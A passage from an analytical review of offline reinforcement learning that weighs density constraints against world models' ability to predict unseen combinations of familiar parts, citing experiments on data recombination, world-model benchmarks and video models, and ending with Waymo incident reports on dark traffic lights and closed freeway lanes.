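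The sampler is itself biased against rare situations. If each of three independent parts is in an unusual setting 1% of the time, the sampler produces all three together once in a million draws, even if the model has thousands of examples of each. Pitis and colleagues therefore tried two rebalanced versions. One evens out the frequencies of everything the sampler can produce. The other favours states that matter for the task, which requires someone to know which states those are.

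In the second step, the model receives a mask, a table of which parts affect one another at that moment, and can use only those influences. CoDA, an earlier method from the same group, needed no predictions because it swapped unconnected parts between real transitions. Swapping works only if the mechanisms share no inputs, but in the sweeping task both boxes depend on the hook.

### A shortcut through unvisited space

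The first experiment used the square arena described earlier, in which horizontal and vertical movements are independent except in the top right quadrant. The record held 40,000 moves, all along two sides of the square. The agent had to get from the bottom left corner to the top right. It could follow the recorded route around the edge, but the best path ran diagonally through the middle, where the record had no moves.

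Pitis and colleagues first measured how well three kinds of model predicted moves. The table gives the models' mean squared error, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five seeds.

| Model | Recorded moves | Recombined moves | Random states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfactored | 0.14 | 0.95 | 4.40 |
| Factored, same pattern everywhere | 0.36 | 0.41 | 3.17 |
| Factored, separate pattern in the top right | 0.23 | 0.33 | 2.03 |

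The unfactored model was the best of the three on recorded moves but the worst on recombined ones, so a developer who chose among them by testing on held-out parts of the record would have picked the wrong one. All three had much larger errors on random states and actions, so the factored models had a limited range even in this simple arena.

With the recombined data, the average time to reach the goal fell from 58.5 steps to 22.8 for BCQ, from 45.8 to 22.8 for CQL and from 40.0 to 21.0 for TD3+BC. Agents trained only on the real data went around the edge, while those trained on recombined data cut across. CoDA did nearly as well, at 21 to 25 steps, so most of the benefit in this task came from recombining the data rather than from the learned model. Even data generated from random states and actions reduced the three averages to between 26 and 32 steps.

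An agent that stays in recorded states can still complete this task in roughly twice as many steps, but it can't complete the sweeping task.

### Sweeping both boxes

For the second experiment, an expert controller produced a million simulated transitions. In each run, it swept one box to the side and left the other near the centre. The agents were tested on sweeping both boxes to the same side within 75 steps. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over three seeds.

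| Training data | BCQ | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|
| Real record only | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Recombined, unfactored model | 14.0 | 29.3 |
| Recombined, factored model | 20.7 | 38.7 |
| Recombined and rebalanced, unfactored model | 15.3 | 26.0 |
| Recombined and rebalanced, factored model | 64.7 | 84.0 |

The comparison with an unfactored model changes only the model that predicts outcomes, and keeps the sampling method and learning algorithm the same. The gaps between 15.3% and 64.7%, and between 26.0% and 84.0%, therefore come from the quality of the predictions. Rebalancing, which trains the agent more on states far from the record, helped greatly with the factored model but hardly at all with the unfactored one, probably because the unfactored model predicted poorly in those states. The unfactored runs still used the factorisation to choose which states to sample, so they don't show how an agent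 would do without any factorisation.

This is the most direct support so far for premises 3 and 4 together. A model trained on sweeps of single boxes predicted sweeps of two boxes well enough for an agent to learn a task that requires them. The experiment did not measure how much a density constraint would hurt performance. The agent that succeeded 2% of the time was free to enter the goal states and failed because it had no experience of them. Those states have zero density in the record, so a hard density constraint would have prevented success however good the model was.

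The researchers supplied the factorisation in both experiments. In the arena, they wrote the mask from the true rules. They had no true rules for the sweeping task, so they used the heuristic that the boxes affect each other only when they are within 5 cm, and that the hook always affects both. The assumption about the hook is false, because it moves a box only when it touches it. This error means the model needs more data, but it is safer than leaving out a real influence, which can make the model confidently wrong, as in the hidden-interaction example. The researchers also used knowledge of the task to rebalance the samples by the positions of the boxes.

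### The constraint was still there

BCQ and TD3+BC keep the agent's actions close to those in its data. Pitis and colleagues trained both algorithms on the enlarged dataset without removing this constraint.

Someone who favours density constraints could accept this result and apply the constraint to the enlarged dataset. The protection would then depend on how accurate the factorisation is. In the grid of winds and roads, where a gap in the hills made road 6 unexpectedly slow in wind 7, an additive model would fill that cell with wrong predictions. The cell would then pass a density check on the enlarged data, and the car would be allowed to take road 6 in wind 7. A developer who does this should keep real and generated transitions separate, to be able to tell which states are supported only by predictions.

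It is unclear whether the agents needed the safeguards. SAC, an algorithm designed for agents that can run new trials, has no such safeguard and failed on every version of the sweeping data. But CQL, which is conservative, also failed on all of them.

### Familiar anchors and familiar differences

COCOA, the method of Song and colleagues, applies caution separately to a state's anchor and to the state's difference from that anchor. Suppose the recorded positions run from 0 to 10 and the agent is at 12. If the anchor is 9, the difference is 3. The record contains positions near 9 and many pairs that are 3 apart, so both parts are familiar even though 12 is not.

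The difficulty is finding a good anchor. Song and colleagues train a model that runs backwards, predicting the previous state from the current state and the action that led to it. Starting from a recorded state, the algorithm picks a recorded action and repeats it with small random changes, which carries the backward run away from the recorded states. The same run read forwards is an example of how to return to them, and a separate policy learns from these examples. When the agent must act, this policy takes one imagined step towards the recorded states, or three on a few datasets, and the state it reaches is the anchor.

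Song and colleagues added COCOA to four existing algorithms and tested them on D4RL locomotion datasets with four seeds. Two of the algorithms, MOPO and MOBILE, train the agent in a world model and penalise uncertainty.

| Base algorithm | Average alone | Average with COCOA | Datasets improved | Largest loss on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 61.6 | 64.0 | 10 of 12 | 31.3 to 23.8 |
| IQL | 77.0 | 77.3 | 3 of 9 | 73.9 to 66.9 |
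| MOPO | 67.2 | 70.1 | 7 of 12 | 62.8 to 39.5 |
| MOBILE | 70.6 | 74.8 | 9 of 12 | 40.9 to 29.5 |

IQL's average would have fallen without its gain on a single hopper dataset. When the researchers added COCOA to MOPO and MOBILE, they searched for the best penalty strength and length of imagined runs on each dataset, but they ran the original algorithms with existing settings, so some of the improvement may come from tuning. On NeoRL, whose data come from more cautious behaviour, COCOA raised MOPO's average from 28.5 to 44.4, although one of the nine scores fell from 65.9 to 42.4.

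The choice of anchor matters a great deal, and dividing a state badly can apparently be worse than not dividing it at all. When Song and colleagues replaced the learned policy with a search through 30 randomly drawn candidates, CQL's average dropped to 48.4, well below its score without COCOA. On one dataset of mixed medium and expert behaviour, the score fell from 95.0 to 15.8.

COCOA is weaker evidence for the overconservatism argument than the sweeping task is. The base algorithms kept their own constraints or penalties, so the experiments didn't test the effect of relaxing them, and D4RL scores don't isolate performance in unfamiliar states.

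### Learning which parts interact

Supplying a mask by hand is practical for two boxes, but a busy street has too many interacting objects, so researchers have tried to learn masks from data, with mixed results. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, reports that CoDA with a learned mask more than doubled the effective amount of data in the video game Pong.

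The same approach did badly in a simulated kitchen. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, used recordings in which a robot arm performed its tasks in only a few fixed orders, so the light, for example, was on only when the microwave was open. They tested the robot with the other objects in new arrangements. CoDA took its mask from the attention weights of a transformer, a type of neural network. These weights did not recover the true influences, so CoDA generated physically impossible transitions.

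Armengol Urpí and colleagues' own method, CAIAC, learns only which objects the robot is affecting. For each object j, it estimates

Cⱼ(s) = I(S′ⱼ ; A | S = s)

which is the amount of information that the robot's action A gives about the object's next state S′ⱼ when the current state is s. If Cⱼ falls below a threshold, the algorithm treats the object as unaffected and swaps in its states from another recording.

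| Task in a new arrangement | CAIAC | CoDA with learned mask | No recombined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the kettle | 81% | 18% | 7% |
| Open the microwave | 75% | 7% | 1% |
| Slide the cabinet open | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| Turn on the bottom burner | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Switch on the light | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Open the hinged cabinet | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Armengol Urpí and colleagues suspect that the last four tasks were hard because the recordings never included the arm movements needed to perform them from the starting position. If so, those movements were missing from the data as black ice is missing from the Florida driver's experience, and swapping objects could not provide them.

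A wrong mask can also hurt performance. In a task where a robot pushes two cubes, an agent trained on data recombined with the transformer's mask did worse than one trained without recombined data. Earlier work reported good results for CoDA in this environment, but it used a hand-written rule to detect influence.

CAIAC avoids part of the problem by assuming that objects hardly ever affect one another. That is reasonable for a kettle and a microwave but would be dangerous in traffic, where a braking car affects the car behind it. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, do learn interactions between objects. They count object i as affecting object j if removing i would change what happens to j:

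p(s′ⱼ | s) ≠ p(s′ⱼ | s without object i)

Researchers can't remove an object from a recorded moment, so a learned model has to predict what would have happened without it. In the main version of the method, the model learns this from recordings in which some of the objects are absent. But a state with an object removed may be unlike anything in the data, and Chuck and colleagues warn that a bad prediction there can look like an interaction. This is circular, because the agent then needs reliable predictions about unfamiliar states to find the structure that was supposed to make such predictions reliable. The researchers reduce the problem by repeatedly retraining the model on its own estimates of which objects interact.

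Chuck and colleagues used the result to select useful experience for the agent, not to generate new combinations. This cut the amount of experience the agent needed by up to a factor of four. Both their method and CAIAC start from a state that someone has already divided into objects.

### Generating data for new robot tasks

Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, went further by generating complete datasets for tasks with no recorded data. They used a simulated robot arm and 64 tasks, each combining one of four objects, one of four obstacle settings and one of four objectives, such as pushing the object or placing it on a shelf. They trained on expert data from 14 of these tasks. Their generator is a diffusion model that produces single transitions. It has a separate encoder for each object, obstacle and objective, and it learns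 from data how these influence one another.

For each new task, the generator produced about a million transitions, and TD3+BC learned a policy from them. The researchers ran each policy ten times in the simulator. If a policy succeeded often enough, they added the data it had learned from to the training set and retrained the generator. After four rounds, the best policies for 32 test tasks succeeded 55% of the time on average, 22 percentage points more than after the first round. An online learning algorithm that started with the same expert data and practised each new task for 100,000 steps almost never succeeded.

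These test runs took about 20,000 simulator steps per task, so the method isn't purely offline. They identified which combinations the model predicts well, and the overconservatism argument includes no method for doing that. A failed test in a simulator uses up only computing time, but testing on a public road would be the risky act that a density constraint is meant to prevent.

The generator also learned little about failure. Nearly all its training data came from successful experts, and Pham and colleagues found that its signal for the end of a failed episode did not depend on the robot, the object or anything else in the scene. An agent trained on the generated data could learn accurately how to succeed at a new task but almost nothing about how the task can go wrong.

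In a version that learned policies directly, without generating data, the learned connections produced about twice the success rate of an earlier network whose connections researchers had designed by hand for these tasks. How the state was divided still mattered, since a similar diffusion model that cut it into arbitrary pieces had the lowest success rate of all the models after the first round.

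*RoboDream* (2026) is a world model that generates videos of robot demonstrations. It takes the arm movement, the object and the scene as separate inputs, so a user can combine a recorded movement with a new object or background, including ones absent from training. The resulting videos may be useful training data, but even in a convincing video, the object can slide or tip in a way that the real one would not.

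None of these methods discovers the parts and their interactions entirely by itself. But Pham and colleagues found that an unstructured generator can generalise without being given the parts if it is trained on enough combinations. On the full set of 256 tasks, which adds three more robot arms, it generalised poorly after training on 56 tasks but well after training on 98. When the generator was trained on more than 182 tasks, agents trained on its data came within 15% of the performance of agents trained on real data.

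## Tests of learned world models on unseen combinations

The agent that learned to sweep two boxes from recordings of one used a model in which the researchers had specified that the boxes affect each other only when they are close together. Most current world models are large neural networks that learn from recordings, and no one specifies which parts of a scene affect which. If these networks can't predict new combinations of familiar parts, premise 3 holds only where an engineer has already worked out those interactions.

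### Familiar parts in rare combinations

AnyGoal, a benchmark that Nam and colleagues published in October 2026, tests this by changing an agent's goal. It has four simulated base tasks and eight variants:

- In TwoRoom, an agent passes through a gap between two rooms to reach a target. In TR-Route, it follows a bent path instead.
- In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a marked spot. In Avoid-T it goes to a corner without touching the block, in Stack-T it places the block over the mark the other way up, and in Anti-goal it pushes the block away from the mark.
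- In Insert-Peg, a robot arm puts a peg into a slot. In Avoid-Peg it moves around the slot without touching the peg, and in Extract-Peg it pulls the peg out.
- In Cube, a robot arm picks up a cube and moves it. In Cube-Hop the hand moves and turns but leaves the cube alone, and in Cube-Diagonal it grips the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces.

TR-Route, Avoid-T, Avoid-Peg and Cube-Hop are free-space variants, in which the agent only has to move itself. In the other four, the agent has to make precise contact with an object.

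The expert in the Push-T recordings always heads for the block. The recordings therefore contain many positions far from the block and movements in every direction, but few movements that start far from the block and lead farther away, which Avoid-T needs. Nam and colleagues checked positions, angles, actions and other variables one at a time to confirm that the parts of each variant were familiar. Every variable passed, which required at least 99% of a variant's values to lie within the recorded range and at least 95% to pass each of two tests of how typical they were.

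They then set a density threshold for the whole state and action together, which 99% of the training data passed, and measured how much of each variant also passed. This is the density constraint from the earlier sections, used here for measurement. They chose goals that take the agent well into combinations such a constraint would forbid.

Nam and colleagues tested eight models, all trained only on the base tasks. Five work from images. LeWorldModel, Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict a compressed description of the next image, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate the image itself. The other three receive the true state as a list of numbers, such as positions and angles, so they don't have to locate objects in an image. They get no information about which numbers affect which.

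The researchers measured prediction error and planning success. They expressed each model's error on a variant as a multiple of its error on the base task. For planning, they used the method and settings from Tian and colleagues' study of model exploitation. The goal was a state that came 25 steps later in a recorded run, and the agent had 50 steps to reach it.

### Free movement and contact

The three models given the true state performed differently in free movement than in contact. The table gives their average planning success and the range of their prediction errors after five steps.

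| Variant | Type | Success on base task | Success on variant | Error, as a multiple of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-Route | free space | 99.8% | 100% | 0.01 to 1.03 |
| Avoid-T | free space | 91.3% | 99.6% | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Avoid-Peg | free space | 72.2% | 87.3% | 0.08 to 1.5 |
| Cube-Hop | free space | 25.3% | 77.3% | 0.06 to 30 |
| Anti-goal | contact | 91.3% | 79.3% | 13 to 52 |
| Stack-T | contact | 91.3% | 64.0% | 70 to 476 |
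| Extract-Peg | contact | 72.2% | 20.4% | 3.6 to 54 |
| Cube-Diagonal | contact | 25.3% | 16.2% | 0.58 to 1,026 |

None of the three models lost planning success on any free-space variant, and all three lost it on every contact variant.

The error multiples can mislead because they depend on how accurate each model was to begin with. On Cube-Diagonal, the small true-state version of DriftWorld improved to 0.58 times its base error, while the other two models got about a thousand times worse. But its base error was about a thousand times theirs, so the three resulting errors are about 0.03, 0.05 and 0.05. On Extract-Peg, all three are about 0.19. The 476-fold increase on Stack-T starts from a mean squared error of only 0.000005, and that model still reached the goal in 71% of attempts.

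Planning success can also overstate or understate how well a model handles new combinations. The free-space variants are often easier than the base tasks, since moving a hand is easier than moving a cube, and many paths lead to the goal, so a planner can succeed with a poor model. On Cube-Hop, one true-state model's error after 25 steps was 181 times its base level, yet its planning success rose from 21% to 58%. Extract-Peg may be a harder task than Insert-Peg, which would explain some of the drop in success. Nam and colleagues didn't train a model on Extract-Peg for comparison, because they used the variants only for testing, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the new combination.

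Contact probably causes trouble because it depends on several variables at once. Their combination can be new even when each value is familiar, so the theory section's condition for predicting an unseen combination may not hold. Cube-Diagonal is hardly a recombination, because gripping a cube by its edges is a kind of contact that the record lacks.

### Models that work from images

Real robots usually rely on camera images rather than true positions. The next table shows how the five image models' planning success, in per cent, changed from a base task to a variant.

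| Model | TwoRoom to TR-Route | Push-T to Avoid-T | Push-T to Stack-T | Cube to Cube-Hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 89 to 81 | 85 to 27 | 85 to 46 | 31 to 7 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 100 to 100 | 85 to 85 | 85 to 32 | 73 to 75 |
| DINO-WM | 100 to 100 | 74 to 11 | 74 to 41 | 60 to 89 |
| DriftWorld | 90 to 73 | 43 to 0 | 43 to 19 | 31 to 49 |
| IRASim | 76 to 62 | 5 to 0 | 5 to 4 | 11 to 6 |

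Avoid-T requires only free movement, and the true-state models almost never failed it. DINO-WM's success fell from 74% to 11%, even though its prediction error rose by only 14%. One likely reason is that a new arrangement of the agent and the block produces a new image, and a network that infers positions correctly from training images may get them wrong in new ones.

All five models predicted TR-Route at least as well as the base task over 25 steps, but three of them planned worse. DriftWorld's prediction error fell to about 1% of its base level, while its success rate fell from 90% to 73%. Unfamiliar images can't explain the worse planning, because only the agent's position changes in TwoRoom, so every image in TR-Route resembles one from training. The planner looks for the action sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal, measuring distance between images or between the model's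 internal descriptions of them. Nam and colleagues suggest that these distances may not match the distances that matter for the task.

An agent can therefore fail in a place that looks familiar and its model predicts well. A rule that checks only whether the current image resembles the training images would not prevent such failures.

### Copying the expert instead of learning what actions do

A model can fit its training data without learning how actions affect outcomes. If every recorded driver brakes at red lights, a model may learn that cars stop at red lights whatever the driver does with the pedals. It would then predict every recorded trip perfectly, but wrongly predict that a car accelerating towards a red light will stop in time.

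To look for this, Nam and colleagues measured how much LeWorldModel's predictions depend on the action. They took a recorded state s with its recorded action a, replaced the action with each of nine alternatives a′, and averaged the change:

S(s) = (1/9) Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

Here φ is the model's internal representation of its prediction. If S(s) is near zero, the prediction barely depends on the action in that state.

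In all four base tasks, the sensitivity score S was lower where the goal left the expert little choice. For example, the expert heads for the gap between the rooms in TwoRoom and approaches the block before pushing it in Push-T. A low score doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong, since some actions make little difference, and Nam and colleagues didn't show that low sensitivity caused the planning failures. But one would expect this pattern from a model that had partly learned the expert's habits.

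*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) states the underlying problem in the notation of causal inference. Let H be the history so far, A an action and Y what follows. A model trained on recordings learns p(Y | H, A), but a planner needs P(Y | H, do(A)), where do(A) means that someone sets the action from outside. The two are equal only under conditions such as these:

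- Consistency: an action has the same effect when the agent chooses it as it had when the record's driver took it.
- Exchangeability: nothing missing from the record influenced both the action and the outcome. This fails if drivers brake because they see ice that the camera misses. The model then learns that braking leads to skidding.
- Positivity: every action under consideration had some chance of occurring in that situation.

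Positivity is the same condition as the support constraint, β(a | s) > 0. Where it fails, a model can predict an action's effect only by generalizing from other states where the action was taken. In principle, a driving model can learn what the accelerator does from open roads and apply this at a red light. Premise 3 is that models can generalize this way, and low action sensitivity is a sign that they may not.

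A density constraint would protect the agent at the red light if it covers actions as well as states, because the recorded data contain many red lights but few cases of accelerating towards them. The state constraint of Hepburn and colleagues might not help, because it permits any action that leads to a recorded state, and the faulty model would predict that accelerating leads to standing at the light, which is a recorded state.

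Better training can reduce the problem. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) explains how it can arise in models that predict a compressed description of the next image. The training target comes from images that already show the effect of the action, so the predictor may be able to match it without using the action input. *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) proposes also training the model to identify the agent's action from a set of candidates, given what happened before and after. The candidates are actions that the recorded agents might plausibly have taken. If every recorded driver brakes at red lights, all the candidates in that situation are braking, and the model learns nothing from choosing among them.

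Sensorimotor World Model, one of the models in AnyGoal, is trained on a related objective, recovering the action from two successive images. It was the only image model to keep its success rate on Avoid-T, but on Stack-T its success rate fell from 85% to 32%, the largest drop of any model. Training a model to recover actions may be enough for free movement, but it doesn't make up for missing experience of contact.

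### Hallucination and data coverage

Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that world models hallucinate mainly because they lack data, a view that favours density constraints. They define a hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what really happens. Their dataset contains 65,600 trajectories, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated tasks ranging from robot arms to Atari games. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing.

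The tests showed three kinds of hallucination. The model may misread the scene before it predicts anything, for example by showing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from training. It may ignore the action, or it may drift into impossible events over a long prediction, as when the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point. Maps of four tasks showed that the misreading signal was strongest in places the recordings rarely covered, especially near the edges of the covered area.

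Hansen and Wang then looked for warning signs that the model could compute itself. One signal measures how much a prediction differs from the original after it is turned into an image and encoded again. Another measures how much a prediction changes while the model refines it from random noise. A third measures how much predictions differ when they start from different noise. They divided each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because all three rise with motion. On about 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal had a correlation of about −0.80 with prediction accuracy, so high signals usually meant poor predictions.

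They also tested how well various signals separate tasks with a given failure from tasks without it. In this table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Model ignores actions | Scene diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Change after re-encoding | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Wavering during refinement | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Spread across random starts | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Motion in the scene alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest training data | 0.81 | 0.73 |
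| Number of recorded frames | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The number of recorded frames was little better than chance as a predictor. Distance to the training data, which is closer to what a density constraint measures, was clearly worse than the model's own signals. This supports the objection's claim that rarity is a poor guide to where a model is unreliable. However, the comparison is limited because a frame count describes a whole task, while a density constraint applies to individual states. For diverging scenes, the amount of motion alone did about as well as the model's signals, so the signals may partly measure how hard a scene is. All three signals also come from a single model. If it has learned a false rule, such as that wind and slope never interact, its predictions can be wrong even when they are steady and repeatable.

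How Hansen and Wang sampled the training data also mattered. The 20 longest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 shortest only 0.7%. When they sampled all tasks equally instead of all frames, average prediction accuracy and sensitivity to actions both improved without any new data. How well a model predicts rare situations therefore depends on how it was trained as well as on how rare they are.

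The ten held-out tasks test how well the model performs without data from them. They test transfer in general, not just recombination, because Hansen and Wang did not check that every part was familiar. At first, the model's predicted images were worse than those from a rule that repeats the last frame. Planning with the model still scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.118 for random actions. Some of that score may be due to a policy trained to copy recorded actions, which gave the planner its starting guess.

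Hansen and Wang then collected 50 new trajectories per task and continued training. The score rose to 0.325 with data from an agent that sought out states with a high re-encoding signal, and to 0.362 with data from expert policies or human players. Combining all the sources gave 0.390. Data from random actions lowered the score to 0.228, and data from an agent that took no actions lowered it to 0.163, although both greatly improved the model's images. Each score is based on three episodes per task, so small differences between scores are unreliable.

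The model needed some data from each new task to predict it well, as a defender of density constraints would expect. But 50 trajectories are less than 0.1% of the full dataset, so a threshold based on a state's share of the data could exclude a task that the model had learned well enough to score three times as high as random actions.

### Video models and new mixtures of objects

Video generators that predict how a scene will continue are another kind of world model. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained such models from scratch on simulated two-dimensional scenes, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. In one test, each scene had a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which fell and collided. Of the 70 possible groups of four, the researchers kept ten for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others,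 with 100,000 videos of each group.

Every two kinds of object appeared together at least once in the six groups of the smallest training set, but human judges still found 67% of the generated videos of unseen groups physically implausible. With 60 groups, the figure fell to 10%. Neural networks can thus learn to predict new mixtures of colliding objects without being given a factorisation, but here they needed data from most of the possible mixtures to do it well.

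In this experiment, more groups also meant more videos, so the results can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Two studies of still images suggest that variety matters more. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) held the total number of images fixed and found that covering more combinations of properties such as colour and shape helped more than adding examples of each combination. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reached the same conclusion for vision models, and found that large pretrained models had only part of the structure needed to generalize to unseen combinations. If world models behave the same way, their accuracy in an unseen state depends largely on how many different combinations of its parts are in the training data. Data density doesn't measure this, because it counts only examples of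 the state itself.

Kang, Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on videos of red balls and blue squares sometimes turned a red square into a ball. Every red object in the training videos had been a ball. The researchers call this case-based generalisation, because the model imitates the nearest training example instead of applying a rule.

The models did even worse on values outside the training range. For a ball moving at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on three million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range and 0.427 outside it. More data and larger models did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. Accurate predictions in familiar conditions therefore don't prove that a model has learned the law behind them. These cases don't count against premise 3, though, because they involve a new element, like black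 ice for the driver from Florida.

Recombination is harder to study in the newest commercial video models because outsiders don't know their training data. *AxE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models, including Wan 3.0 and Kling 4.0, on recordings of people and robots handling objects. The researchers paired original scenes with variants that changed the action, the surroundings or both. For example, one original shows a person moving a marker wrapped in a towel, and a variant replaces the towel with paper. Each model received the first frame and a description of the action, and some also received a camera path. The researchers then compared the events in each generated video with those in a real recording.

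The best score for getting events right in both timing and content was 13 out of 100. The models did almost as badly on the originals as on the variants, with a gap of at most 3.2 points. Xu and colleagues also measured how consistently a model scored within each pair, and the highest value was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a model that succeeded at random would get a low value on this measure even if nothing in the scene changed. These models are poor at predicting the outcome of a described action, but the results provide little evidence about whether new combinations make prediction harder.

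### A lamp in an earthquake

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a video model can learn a rule and apply it in rare conditions. The researchers further trained six existing video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps swinging from a ceiling in an earthquake. Each model received the ceiling's movement and had to produce the lamp's. The researchers gave the models no equations and didn't reward them for obeying physics. Before this training, none of the six produced a normal swing in any of 60 tests.

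Li and colleagues then tested the models on 400 new cases with different earthquakes, buildings, cord lengths or hanging objects, such as a birdcage. The best model, Wan 2.2, placed the object within 19 mm of its true horizontal position on average, less than one pixel. They also halved, replaced or stopped the earthquake midway to check that the models responded to the shaking instead of replaying a typical swing. Wan followed 60 of 63 changes accurately, four of the other models each followed between 53 and 63, and the weakest followed 27.

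A further test concerned large swings. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. Its period T depends on the starting angle θ₀, in radians, roughly as

T(θ₀) ≈ T₀ (1 + θ₀² / 16)

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing. The exact formula gives a period 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. This effect was almost invisible in training, where the nonlinear terms accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement. Five of the six models nevertheless reproduced it when they saw two seconds of swinging first. An agent with such a model would have good reason to trust its predictions about wide swings, although a density constraint would treat them as rare.

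From a single still frame at 60 degrees, only Wan reproduced the effect, in three runs out of four. HunyuanVideo left the lamp motionless in mid-air. It had learned how the lamp swings but couldn't infer from one image that it was about to swing. This resembles the difference between the image models and the true-state models in AnyGoal, where some of the failures came from errors in perceiving the scene rather than in predicting what would happen next.

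The training data probably explain much of why these models responded so well to the shaking while LeWorldModel was partly insensitive to its actions. An earthquake moves the ceiling independently of the lamp's motion, so the same swing occurs with many different shakes, and a model that ignored the shaking would make large errors in training. The experts in AnyGoal chose their actions based on the state and the goal, so a model can predict much of what happens without learning what the actions do. Developers who want an agent to cope with rare situations can therefore gain a lot by varying the recorded actions, even in familiar states.

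After the lamp, which never hits anything, Li and colleagues tested a double pendulum and a block that rocks on its edges. The models learned sustained motion more accurately than brief impacts. The same division between free movement and contact appeared in AnyGoal.

### The version of premise 3 that survives

Premise 3 is only that a world model can predict accurately in some new combinations of familiar parts. Current models can do this even without a supplied factorisation, as the true-state models in Avoid-T and the video models of the swinging lamp show. The stronger claim that a model that has learned the parts can generally be trusted to predict their combination is false. It fails most clearly where objects touch, but it can also fail in free movement if the model has to work from images or has learned the expert's habits.

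The American driver's trip along an empty British road is mostly free movement, which models predict fairly well. Whether the head-on swerve ends in a collision or a near miss depends on how the two cars move together. Models are worst at predicting this kind of interaction, and wrong predictions about it do the most harm.

Relaxing a density constraint safely would require the agent to tell such cases apart before acting. Hansen and Wang's signals are promising, but they used them to steer an agent towards situations that its model predicts badly, rather than away from them. Nam and colleagues did not test whether a model's uncertainty rises on the contact variants where its predictions fail. Until someone tests this, a developer could loosen the constraint with a cruder rule that allows new combinations only where nothing is close enough for the agent to touch.

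## Case reports from driverless cars and robots

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs thousands of driverless cars on public roads. These cars sometimes encounter rare situations that have a well-known correct response. For example, a driver treats a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop and stays out of a lane closed by cones. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars hesitated too much at dead traffic lights and not enough at lanes closed by cones.

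### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights on major roads. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars across the city stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and that some blocked intersections. Waymo suspended its service until Sunday evening.

Waymo designed its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes requests remote confirmation before crossing. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited on streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and says it had worked in smaller outages.

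A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a step can fail. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once per 100 minutes of driving, and remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. The fleet sends about ten a minute, so nobody waits long. In a power cut, each car asks once per 25 minutes of driving, so the fleet starts sending 40 a minute. The backlog grows towards 500 cars, at which point the 500 still driving send only as many requests as the staff can answer. A car that joins the queue at that point waits 25 minutes. Referring rare situations to a human causes little delay as long as too many cars don't meet them at the same time.

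It is less clear whether the cars were overconservative. The 7,000 crossings suggest that they could usually handle a dark signal, but Waymo doesn't say how many of those crossings needed a confirmation first, or how often the remote check changed what the car did. The requests mostly wasted time if staff nearly always told the car to go ahead, but some may have prevented crashes if staff often corrected it. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society urged Waymo to be much more open about the traffic jams and other recent incidents.

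Some hesitation was probably justified, because police had taken over some of the intersections. A car that treats a dark signal as a four-way stop while an officer is directing traffic may drive into traffic that the officer has just waved through. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a later collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating its software for intersections where police direct traffic on November 6, 2026.

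After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This seems a better remedy than making the cars request confirmation less often. A single dark signal could mean a broken light or a fault in the car's cameras, but the cause is much clearer when the car has data showing that the whole district has lost power. Waymo also said it was revising the confirmation step to suit a larger fleet.

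### Cars in closed freeway lanes

The opposite failure began in Phoenix in April 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists six events on April 11 and 19 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

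Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software on 3,871 cars and began returning them to freeways on June 25. The update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help.

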